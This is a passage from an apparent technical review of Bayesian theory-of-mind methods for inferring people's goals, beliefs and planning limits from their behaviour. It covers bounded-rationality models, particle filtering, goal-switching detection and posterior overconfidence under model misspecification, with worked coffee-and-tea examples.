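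In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their key presses was slower than the game's real physics. An assistant then used this estimate to work out, at each key press, where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever thruster would take it there under the game's real physics.

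With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are only indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were correct, because the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is presumably easier to land. Nobody could compare the inferred physics with what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also note that a player might know the true physics but use a simpler version because they cannot plan with the true one in time. A player with this planning limit could press the same keys as one with a false belief.

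### Distraction

The parameter β covers unreliability at only one stage of the process. In the treasure-hunt model of Ying and colleagues, for example, β appears in the formula for choosing an action but not in the one for updating beliefs. An observer unsure how careful someone is can put a probability distribution over β instead of using a single value.

Suppose Ana is distracted with probability 0.3. When she is attentive, she takes the step that fits her goal and belief with probability 0.9, as before. When she is distracted, she takes it with probability 0.6, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4 instead of 2.2. The other probabilities are unchanged.

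| Probability that Ana walks left | Attentive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| If she wants coffee | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| If she wants tea | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| On average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When Ana walks left, the probability that she wants coffee rises to 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.686. It was 0.74 when the observer was sure that she was attentive, so allowing for distraction makes the same step weaker evidence. The probability that she is distracted stays at 0.3 after this one step, because she goes left half the time whether she is attentive or distracted.

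Her next step gives evidence about whether she is distracted, assuming her state of mind lasts for both steps. If she sees the coffee and then turns right, the probability of distraction rises to 0.40. If she takes the coffee, it falls to 0.24. Turning back is a little odd for an attentive person, who would usually have gone straight to the correct place.

The possibility of distraction also weakens the detour as evidence that Ana started with a false belief. The turn now raises the probability of a false belief to only 0.40, compared with 0.53 in the previous version of the example. The probability that she wants tea is 0.67 instead of 0.76. An observer that used the average reliability of 0.81 throughout would reach almost the same probability for tea (0.66), but it could not infer whether Ana was distracted, so it could not judge how far to trust her next step.

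### Temptation

Many human errors are systematic, not random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer that could explain each cigarette only as a preference or a random error would conclude that the person likes to smoke, because they smoke too often for random error to be plausible.

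They model this kind of behaviour with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome *d* steps away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* is 1, a doughnut worth 5 that is three steps away counts for 5/4 = 1.25, and a meal worth 9 at a vegetarian café five steps away counts for 9/6 = 1.5. Someone choosing between them sets off for the café. But if the route passes the doughnut shop, at its door the doughnut counts for 5 and the café meal, now two steps away, for only 3.

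The outcome depends on whether the person foresees this change of mind. Evans and colleagues call a person who doesn't foresee it Naive. She sets off for the café and ends up with a doughnut. A Sophisticated person knows what she would do at the shop door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. With a detour of one step, the café is still worth 9/7 ≈ 1.29 to her, which is better than heading for a doughnut.

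The observer jointly infers what the person values, what she believes about which places are open, how steeply she discounts, whether she is Naive or Sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. Evans and colleagues showed their model three trips by the same person. She ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise.

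Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but the margin is 7 points either way, so the result is also compatible with an even split. It does show that people don't just count visits, since a count would favour the doughnut shop by two to one.

People also tend to think of other explanations before temptation. When participants wrote their own explanations without knowing about the person's earlier trips, they tended to suggest a false belief, for example that he didn't know there was a closer doughnut shop, or a plain preference. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the path only for a narrow range of values. In the example above, a Naive person stops at the doughnut shop on the way to the café only if the café is worth between 7.5 and 15. If it were worth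 less, she would have set out for the doughnut, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the shop.

### Planning a few steps at a time

Every model described so far assumes that the other agent works out a complete plan, even if it then slips or changes its mind. People rarely plan this fully, and in many tasks they couldn't. In a workshop version of their paper on mistakes, Alanqary and colleagues note that eight blocks can be arranged in about 400,000 ways, and a softmax planner would need a value for each one.

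Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. At each step, it follows its current plan if it has one that covers the situation. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, it does the following:

1. It draws a search budget at random. This is the number of states that it will examine before it stops. Medium budgets are the most likely, because very short plans are little help and very long ones take too much effort.
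2. It searches outwards from where it is. Each state has a score, which is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. The agent usually examines a state with a low score next, but with some randomness.
3. It stops when it reaches the goal or uses up the budget, and adopts the path to the last state it examined as its new plan.

The rough guess causes the agent's mistakes. In a maze with locked doors, the guess might be the distance to the goal if every door were open. An agent with a small search budget then uses its only key on the nearest door and finds a second locked door behind it. An agent with a larger budget would have found the second door during its search and fetched more keys first.

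Some earlier models of short-sighted agents ignored all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. This doesn't work well when the only reward is a distant gem, because the agent would have no reason to walk towards it. The agent of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can be short-sighted and still head in roughly the right direction. The observer also has less to compute, because it has to simulate only the few steps that the other agent would have planned, not a complete solution for every possible goal.

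Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two more kinds of mistake to this agent. It may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it did not intend. They compared the model's inferences with people's in two experiments.

In the first, 18 people watched an agent move through mazes towards one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one maze, the agent used up a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, which put the gem permanently out of reach. At that moment, both people and the model inferred that the agent wanted the red gem. A softmax planner instead lowered the probability of the red gem, because a planner seeking that gem would have collected the other keys first. Across 16 mazes, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87.

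In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it had stacked "paer", people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax planner favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.86.

Simpler models matched or beat the full model on some kinds of mistake. When the agent only took a wrong step, models that allowed only for slips fitted people's judgements slightly better in both experiments. The softmax planner also did well on planning mistakes with the blocks, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, and a detour that short looks like a slip. The full model did better when mistakes had lasting effects. An observer that expects only brief slips could therefore use a simpler model, but it would misread a person who has just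 locked herself out.

Alanqary and colleagues also asked people whether the agent had made a mistake. Participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% of those with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. People seem able to work out the goal behind a mistake without being able to say what kind of mistake it was. If so, an artificial observer that only has to infer the goal may not need to identify the kind of mistake either, but a tutor would, because a pupil who misspells a word needs different help from one who drops a block.

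### Measuring how much someone plans

The observer in these experiments averages over search budgets, but it doesn't learn whether one agent generally plans further ahead than another. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates such differences from behaviour by fitting a separate distribution over budgets for each agent or group of agents, jointly with the agents' goals.

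They begin with a case that choice noise cannot explain. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the path is easy to find. In a second maze, the path to the orange star is harder to find, though not longer, and the agent goes to the blue star. The softmax rule depends only on how good each option is, which has not changed, so no value of β predicts the switch. A model with limited search does predict it, because the agent can fail to find the harder path.

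Jacob and colleagues can try every possible budget with almost no extra computation because they use algorithms that can stop at any time and still give an answer. To predict what an agent with a budget of 20 would do, the computer has to pass through budgets 1 to 19, so it also gets the predictions for those.

In mazes with five simulated agents, this method predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, against 20% for a softmax model with a fitted β. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of what each exit was worth. The simulated agents searched exactly as the method assumes, but human players may not.

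With human players, the gain in prediction nearly disappears. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when it fitted a budget for each level of player, compared with 43.6% for a single fixed budget. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the method did no better overall than the softmax version. A chess coach might still learn something from the estimated budgets, which rose with a player's own rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move.

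A person's planning depth also changes from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to estimate the reward they are trying to obtain, and the standard version assumes that they look indefinitely far ahead. Kim and colleagues trained one simulated person for each of several planning depths, all pursuing the same reward. They then fitted a network that estimates how much weight each depth should have in each situation.

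This raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% on the road and from 63% to 72% on the highway. A blend of several simulated people can imitate more kinds of behaviour than one can, so better prediction alone would not prove that planning depth is what varies. Measures based on the inferred depth also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which gives the interpretation some independent support. Kim and colleagues themselves call the weights a proxy for planning depth.

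### A planner and an anti-planner

All these methods infer both goals and limitations from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour would be enough to separate the two.

Imagine an observer that has watched Ana for so long that it can predict everything she would do in any situation. She always takes coffee and never tea. One explanation is that she wants coffee and does whatever best serves that goal. Another is that she wants tea but always does whatever serves that goal worst. Someone like this is an anti-planner. If *p* is a planner that turns a goal *R* into behaviour, then the anti-planner −*p* treats every goal as if it were the opposite one:

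−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

The two minus signs cancel, so an anti-planner with the opposite goal behaves exactly like the planner, in every kitchen and with every drink. Both hypotheses therefore have the same likelihood whatever Ana does, and Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between them where it started:

P(planner, coffee | behaviour) / P(anti-planner, tea | behaviour) = P(planner, coffee) / P(anti-planner, tea)

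If the observer began with no opinion, it would still have none after twenty years. It could predict perfectly that Ana would pick up the coffee, but it would not know whether handing her the cup was kind.

The anti-planner is absurd, but a preference for simplicity, which scientists usually use to choose between theories that fit the same data, doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By that measure, the planner and the anti-planner are almost equally simple, because adding two minus signs to a program for the planner turns it into a program for the anti-planner.

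Simplicity may even make matters worse. Some of the shortest descriptions of Ana are ones that nobody would accept:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She does what she does, whatever she wants | Nothing |
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
| She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not to do what she does |

Each of these needs only a record of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A description that people would recognise as Ana would have to separate her wishes from her biases, and biases are intricate. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to contain thousands of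 such facts.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove part of this argument: the absurd descriptions are among the shortest in any reasonable programming language, and a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. They also argue that the sensible description is longer than the absurd ones, but state this only as a conjecture. The proven part is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to tell Ana's goal from its opposite.

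### What would settle it

The proof applies to an observer that has only the agent's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Real observers have more to work with, though it helps with different problems.

The most common remedy is to assume something about how people choose. The softmax rule already excludes the anti-planner if β must be positive. Without that constraint, an anti-planner would be indistinguishable from a planner with the opposite utilities, since exp(β*U*) stays the same when β and *U* both change sign. Researchers in this field almost always assume a positive β without saying so. The assumption is safe because hardly anyone consistently pursues the opposite of what they want.

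Even if β is positive, a milder ambiguity remains. If Ana chooses coffee nine times in ten, then β times the difference in utility is about 2.2. She might care a lot and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. A helper should hand her coffee in either case, but the difference matters if it has to weigh her wish for coffee against someone else's wish for the last of the milk.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an observer can learn more about people who are still finding out what they like if it makes more detailed assumptions about them. Suppose someone is working out which kind of film to watch. If the observer assumes only that they eventually stop missing out on better choices, it can learn which kind is best for them, but no method can guarantee to learn how much better it is. If the observer assumes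 instead that they follow a softmax rule with a known β and that their own estimates become accurate, it can learn the relative values too. Under that rule, a viewer who prefers thrillers still sometimes picks a comedy, and how often they do so shows how narrowly thrillers beat comedies, which the observer couldn't tell if they always picked thrillers. These inferences can be wrong if the assumption is wrong, so an observer that assumes noise when the real cause is temptation will confidently misjudge the smoker.

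Shared priors about people can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and lapses, and often agree. Their proof applies to people as much as to machines, so people must be relying on common assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. An artificial observer could adopt these assumptions. When two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, only the prior can favour one of them, so adopting these assumptions can help even when more data would not. But the observer cannot check such a prior against behaviour. The assumptions also vary between cultures, and a person can change their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. They offer little guidance about an unfamiliar machine, which may have no human biases and some strange ones of its own.

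Watching people in varied situations helps with most of the ordinary confusions. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident manner that he will win. The call looks the same either way, but if she could see his cards, the two goals would lead to opposite choices. Different landing sites helped Reddy and colleagues in the same way.

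An observer that can interfere can create a revealing situation instead of waiting for one. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses road closures in a traffic simulator to estimate how far ahead drivers effectively plan their routes. If blocking one choice changes another that comes much earlier or later, the two were part of a long plan. The observer only needs to be able to block actions and doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings. But no set of situations can distinguish a planner from an anti-planner, because the two behave identically in all of them.

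Finally, people can tell us what they want. Suppose that after walking left, Ana says "Tea, please", and that people name the drink they want 95% of the time. The probability that she wants tea rises from 0.31 to 0.90. Her request is stronger evidence than her step, and making it takes almost no effort. Such statements may be the only way to distinguish the reluctant smoker from the contented one if both smoke the same number of cigarettes.

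Speech is still behaviour, though, so the observer needs a model of it. The figure of 95% assumes that Ana is sincere and knows what she wants, which is reasonable for a drink but less so for the question of which of her habits are mistakes. People are partly blind to their own biases, and what they say they value shifts even with the order of the questions. Ana's request is therefore good evidence of what she wants this morning, but weaker evidence of whether she would rather be someone who drinks less coffee.

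## Updating the distribution, and noticing when every hypothesis is wrong

Each time Ana takes a step or asks for a drink, the observer has to recompute the probability of every hypothesis about her. In the kitchen, it can do this by exact enumeration, which means applying Bayes' rule to every row of the table. With four hypotheses, this takes four multiplications and gives the correct posterior under the observer's model.

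*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation needed for enumeration as *G* × *B* × *T*, where *G* is the number of possible goals, *B* is the amount of planning the observer simulates for each goal at each step, and *T* is the number of steps. One of the paper's word puzzles has 807 possible goals. If the observer runs up to 100 search iterations per goal at each step, ten steps could take 807,000 iterations.

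The work grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, and every new unknown multiplies that number. If the observer also has to consider whether Ana is distracted, the table in the kitchen example grows from four rows to eight, and if it has to consider whether she has her glasses, the table grows to 16. Adding twenty yes-or-no questions to the original four rows would produce over four million. An agent that replans as it goes would require even more work, because the observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan the agent might have formed at every step.

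### Sampling goals and plans

A particle filter avoids listing every hypothesis by keeping a random sample of them, called particles. Suppose the observer draws 100 particles from its prior about Ana and the sample matches the prior exactly, so that in 40 of them she wants coffee and knows where it is. Each particle starts with a weight of 1. When Ana walks left, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability of that step under the particle's hypothesis, which is 0.9 or 0.1. Those 40 particles now have 36 of the total weight of 50, or 0.72, as in the exact calculation. The observer can then draw 100 new particles in proportion to the weights, so that more of its later computation goes to the more likely hypotheses.

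Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built in 2020 for their replanning agent, is a particle filter in which each particle holds a plan as well as a goal. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of goals from the prior. Give each one an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. At each step, look up the next action in each particle's plan. If the plan has run out or doesn't cover the situation, extend it as the replanning agent would.
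3. Simulate that action and compare the result with what the other agent did. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observation given the simulated result.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample: draw a new set in proportion to the weights.
5. To get the posterior for a goal, add up the weights of all the particles that share it.

Most of the savings come from the second step, because only a few particles need new planning at any one time.

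Resampling can discard the correct explanation. In the kitchen example, with only ten particles, resampling after Ana's first step has a 43% chance of discarding every particle in which she wants tea and knows where it is. That explanation should have a probability of 0.23 after she turns right, but the filter would then give it zero. SIPS has an optional step to repair this. It proposes goals close to the agent's current position, or finds where a particle's simulated path diverged from the real one and replans from there. It then accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities chosen so that the particles still represent the posterior.

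Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a full softmax policy for every goal in advance and then applies Bayes' rule. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path, and the average computing time per step, including preparation.

| Task | SIPS: correct | SIPS: seconds | Baseline: correct | Baseline: seconds |
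|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67% | 2.6 | 92% | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 74% | 0.9 | 33% | 154 |
| Block words, 5 goals | 91% | 4.2 | 56% | 64 |
| Computer intrusion, 20 goals | 87% | 28 | 5% | 1,069 |

The taxi world has only 125 states, so it is easy to solve completely, and the baseline outperformed SIPS there. In the mazes, the baseline needed 55 minutes of preparation, compared with 3 seconds for SIPS, and still did no better than guessing.

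The baseline failed because its calculations had not converged after 250,000 iterations, so its failure is little evidence about the softmax rule itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a version that was given the agent's path in advance and concentrated its computation there. By this point, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did in all four tasks, although it gave that goal a lower probability in the three larger ones. No real observer could use this version, because it requires the agent's future path.

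Some of the test paths came from the same agent model that SIPS assumes, which favours it. On paths from five real people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the mazes and 73% with the blocks, compared with 73% and 87% for simulated agents that matched its assumptions. The mismatch between real people and the assumed model therefore had only a limited effect on accuracy, at least for these few people.

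Researchers often write such models in probabilistic programming languages, which automate much of the inference. SIPS uses Gen. A general-purpose language like Gen will run even a model that makes no sense as an account of a mind. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes an alternative called memo, whose rules reject conceptually incoherent models before they run. These rules prevent some programming errors, but the observer's hypotheses can still leave out the right goal.

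### Simulating instead of calculating

Some models of people are programs that an observer can run without being able to calculate the probabilities of their outputs. The observer can still use such a model by comparing simulated behaviour with real behaviour. Suppose it simulates Ana 1,000 times, drawing her goals and beliefs from the prior each time. It keeps the roughly 500 runs in which she walks left, as the real Ana did, and discards the rest. In 360 of the 500 she wants coffee and knows where it is, so the estimated probability of that hypothesis is again 0.72.

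Only about 154 of the original 1,000 would walk left and then turn right. For a path of thirty steps there might be no exact match, so practical methods accept simulated paths that are similar to the real one. The posterior then depends partly on how the researcher defines "similar".

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time* (Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, 2024) uses this approach to infer which of two charging stations a robot prefers. The robot also prefers to save energy, so it may settle for the nearer station. For each candidate pair of preferences, the method trains a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, runs it on the same map and measures how much its path overlaps with the observed one. The posterior from one map becomes the prior for the next.

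Ten people judged the same robots in eight tasks, each with a new robot and five images of its movements. In one task the robot always chose the red station, which was always nearer, and only the fifth image revealed that it preferred blue. Without any tuning to the human data, the model accounted for 78% of the variation in people's average ratings (an *R*² of 0.78).

The model was more cautious than people, but the scoring may partly explain this. People rated how likely the robot was to prefer each station, while the model's rating was its average estimate of how much the robot valued each one. Zhang and colleagues rescaled both sets of ratings so that each pair summed to one. A model that was certain the robot valued red at 6 and blue at 4 would therefore get 0.6 for red and appear unsure which one the robot preferred. Neither the people nor the model had to act on their conclusions,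 so we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra caution would help or hinder.

### Starting simple

Training a new simulated robot for every candidate is slow, and a rougher model may suit an observer that has to keep up with a person. *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2018) proposed starting with the simplest model and replacing it only when the person does something surprising. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best.

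Pöppel and Kopp tested an extended version in *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) on 687 paths that people took through small mazes with four possible exits. Each person got six mazes, two under each of three conditions. In the first, people could see the whole maze and their exit. In the second, they could see the whole maze but didn't know which exit was theirs. In the third, they could see their exit but only the nearest walls.

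The full model covers 192 combinations of four goals, 24 arrangements of the exits, and whether the person knows the walls. The simplest model assumes the person knows everything, so it includes only the four goals. Two intermediate models allow for ignorance of the exits or of the walls.

The switching method starts with the simplest model and adds up the surprise, −log *P*(action), of each action under that model. When the total passes a threshold, the method checks how well each of the three simple models explains all the actions so far and adopts the best. It also raises the threshold by 50% so that it doesn't keep switching between models.

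| Model | Whole maze and exit known | Exit unknown | Walls unknown | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 33.2 |
| Simplest | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1.2 |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 2.6 |

The three middle columns show the average total surprise per path, so lower is better. Switching was about 13 times as fast as the full model. It also predicted people's moves better in two conditions and equally well in the third.

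The full model predicts worse even though it contains all the others, partly because it spreads its probability over many explanations and so makes weak predictions. But it also stores separate probabilities for the goal, the exits and the walls, and multiplies them together, the same shortcut that lost information about Ana's false belief in the two-cupboard example. The result is therefore a good argument that switching is better than this particular model, but a weaker argument against proper joint inference.

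Pöppel and Kopp point out a flaw in their surprise measure. If two routes are equally good, whichever one the person takes has a probability of at most 0.5 and adds at least 0.69 to the total. A person who made 29 such choices would pass the starting threshold of 20 without doing anything odd. Their alternative measure, log(1 + *P*max − *P*(action)), compares the action with the most probable one and gives zero in this case. It takes longer to compute because the observer has to evaluate every available action.

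### When the goal changes

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, worked out when an observer can rely on its posterior. They use "type" to mean a complete description of how another agent behaves. The observer's predictions eventually become correct if the agent's type never changes and the observer started with a prior above zero on every type in its hypothesis space, including the true one. Even then, the observer may never learn which type is the true one, because two types can behave alike from some point onwards.

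The guarantee fails if the type changes. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an agent that is randomly assigned one of two types at every step. One type always plays A and the other always plays B. Once the observer has seen both actions, both types have zero probability, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

The softmax rule prevents exact zeros, but the observer can still be very slow to notice a change. Suppose it knows that Ana knows where everything is, and it wants to learn which drink she prefers. Each morning that she goes to the coffee multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by nine. After ten such mornings, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one. If Ana then switches to tea for good, the observer will need ten mornings of tea just to return to even odds.

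The usual remedy is to include in the model the possibility that the agent's goal changes. Before each update, the observer moves some probability from each goal to the others. If it assumes a 5% chance each morning that Ana has changed her favourite, the probability that her favourite is tea settles at about 0.007 while she keeps choosing coffee. One morning of tea raises it to 0.35, and a second raises it to 0.84.

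An observer that recovers this quickly also overreacts to slips. If Ana absent-mindedly goes to the wrong cupboard once, the probability of tea now rises to 0.35 even if she has not changed her mind, when before it would have barely moved. The observer can also never become as certain as before, however long it watches. Someone has to choose the 5%, and that choice determines how readily the observer treats an odd action as a change of mind rather than a slip.

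*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) tested the remedy on a simulated target that headed for three goals in turn. All four algorithms identified the first goal. After the target turned towards the second goal, only the two algorithms that allowed for a change of goal recovered.

Someone who has just drunk three coffees is more likely to want something else than someone who has had none. Earlier models can't represent this because their chance of a switch depends only on the current goal, not on fatigue or satiation. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) addresses this weakness. The earlier models can also require a lot of computation. If every pair of goals has its own switching probability, 30 goals mean 900 possible transitions to consider at each step.

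Albrecht and colleagues examined another remedy, which adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. In their example, this method correctly finds that the two types are equally common. But it can fail when the agent never changes type. If the agent always plays A, and the only alternative type plays A half the time, adding keeps the true type's probability at two thirds however many actions are observed, whereas multiplying would bring it to one. Their guarantee that adding works requires that the types hardly ever choose at random or choose the same action, and most models of people don't meet that condition.

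An observer can also detect that an agent has switched goals before it can identify the new goal. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) does this for a person controlling a mobile robot arm. A neural network uses only the motion to estimate whether the person has switched goals within the last half second. A separate component tracks the probabilities of the possible targets.

### Keeping the useful part of the past

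After a person changes goals, some of what they did before may still matter. For example, vegetables chopped for a salad can go into a stew. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *I've Changed My Mind*, using a robot that helps someone cook one of 30 recipes and has to adapt when the person switches to another.

The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might belong to the current recipe. After every new action, it checks whether any subset still fits a known way of making some recipe. If none does, it concludes that the person has switched recipes. It then looks for past actions consistent with the new one, discarding first those that appear in the fewest recipes. It is therefore more likely to retain an action that several recipes share, such as fetching yogurt, than a step that only one dish requires.

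Ghose and colleagues compared this with a Bayesian filter that includes a probability of switching. They simulated all 870 ordered pairs of recipes. When the simulated person never switched recipes, both methods stopped guessing incorrectly at about the halfway point. When the person did switch, the new method settled on the right recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps, even if the person made a mistake 10% of the time.

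In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the change when the researcher put the yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, while the filter did so only at the last step.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of remembering the right actions, because the robot also chose its own actions to make the person's next one more revealing, which the filter did not do. The method also takes 2 to 5 seconds per action on a powerful graphics card, needs a complete list of recipes, and assumes that the person and the robot take turns and never repeat an action.

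### Goals that nobody listed

For many everyday activities, nobody could list every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities.

Their algorithm extends SIPS by proposing new goals as it runs. At each step, a simple statistical model of spelling suggests words that would complete a partly built tower. Inverse planning then checks whether the earlier moves would make sense for someone spelling each word. If *i* sits on top of *n* and *k*, the model may suggest "pink". If the builder then puts *t* on top of the *p*, "pink" becomes unlikely, because anyone spelling it would have to take the *t* off again to use the *p*.

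To avoid favouring words merely because they come to mind easily, the algorithm gives each new word the weight

*w* = *P*(word, plans and actions) / *Q*(word)

where *Q* is the probability that the spelling model would suggest it. Without this division, a word that the spelling model suggested ten times as often would count for ten times as much, whatever the builder did.

The algorithm was closer to people's guesses than either full enumeration or spelling suggestions alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured this by the overlap between distributions of guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. The algorithm scored 0.33 to 0.36, enumeration 0.31 and spelling alone 0.30 to 0.32. The differences are small, and two halves of the human participants matched each other better (0.44). Of the algorithm's versions, the one that kept only two hypotheses at a time matched people most closely. Like people,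 it sometimes kept guessing words such as "atom" and "custom" after a misleading start.

Proposing goals in this way means the observer doesn't have to plan for hundreds of words. But for each new word, the observer must replay everything the builder has done so far to see whether the word explains it, so in the worst case the work grows with the square of the number of steps. The method also depends on good proposals, because the observer can't infer a goal that is never proposed. Spelling statistics provide good proposals for words, and language models may do so for other goals.

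### Why the posterior becomes confident anyway

Bayes' rule does not reveal when the truth is missing from an observer's hypothesis space. Suppose the observer thinks that Ana wants either coffee or tea, and expects her to go to the cupboard that holds it 90% of the time. In fact, she is putting away clean cups wherever there is room. Over 100 mornings, she goes to the left cupboard 60 times and the right cupboard 40 times.

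Each trip to the left multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by nine, and each trip to the right divides them by nine. The 40 trips to the right cancel 40 of those to the left, which leaves 20. If the odds started even, they are now 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion to one. Yet a coffee drinker should have gone left about 90 times. The chance that such a person would go left 60 times or fewer is around 3 in a million billion.

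Both hypotheses are terrible, but tea is worse, and Bayes' rule only compares them with each other. The standard measure of how badly a hypothesis *m* fits is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

*K*(*m*) = Σ *P*true(*a*) × log[*P*true(*a*) / *P*(*a* | *m*)]

Here the sum runs over the possible actions. The result is 0 for a hypothesis that predicts the true probabilities exactly, 0.31 for coffee and 0.75 for tea. The logarithm of the odds of coffee over tea therefore rises by the difference, 0.44, on average each morning, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.55 a day. As data accumulates, the observer becomes more confident in the coffee hypothesis, even though that hypothesis remains just as inaccurate.

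*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general result for a finite list of hypotheses. If none has a prior of zero and a single hypothesis has the smallest divergence, the posterior probability of that hypothesis approaches 1, even when all of them are false. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a version for much larger hypothesis spaces.

The observer can also become confident in one hypothesis when it is no better than the others. If Ana went to each cupboard half the time on average, coffee and tea would be equally bad explanations. But over 100 mornings, there is only an 8% chance that her trips would split exactly 50–50. Any other split gives odds of at least 81 to one in favour of one drink, and which drink that is depends purely on luck. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect, in which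 a Bayesian becomes strongly convinced that one of two equally bad models is better.

A misspecified posterior can still be useful because it finds the hypothesis that predicts best by this measure. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) says this is a valid result for someone who accepts the measure. If a robot only had to guess which cupboard Ana would open next, it would do better with "coffee" than with "tea", but it would be making a mistake if it brewed her a cup every morning. The posterior's stated uncertainty is also unreliable. A range that should contain the best-fitting value 95% of the time may do so far less often, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

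An observer can limit overconfidence by raising each likelihood to a power below one, known as a learning rate. With a power of 0.1, the 100 mornings count as ten, and the odds in favour of coffee fall to 81 to one. However, the true explanation is still missing from the observer's hypotheses, and in cases where they do include it, the observer learns ten times more slowly.

When an observer acts on a wrong model, its actions may affect which hypothesis is closest. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the divergence depends on how often the learner has taken each action. If a robot that believes the "coffee" hypothesis starts standing by the left cupboard, Ana may put more cups on the right, and "tea" may become the less bad explanation.

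### Testing whether any hypothesis fits

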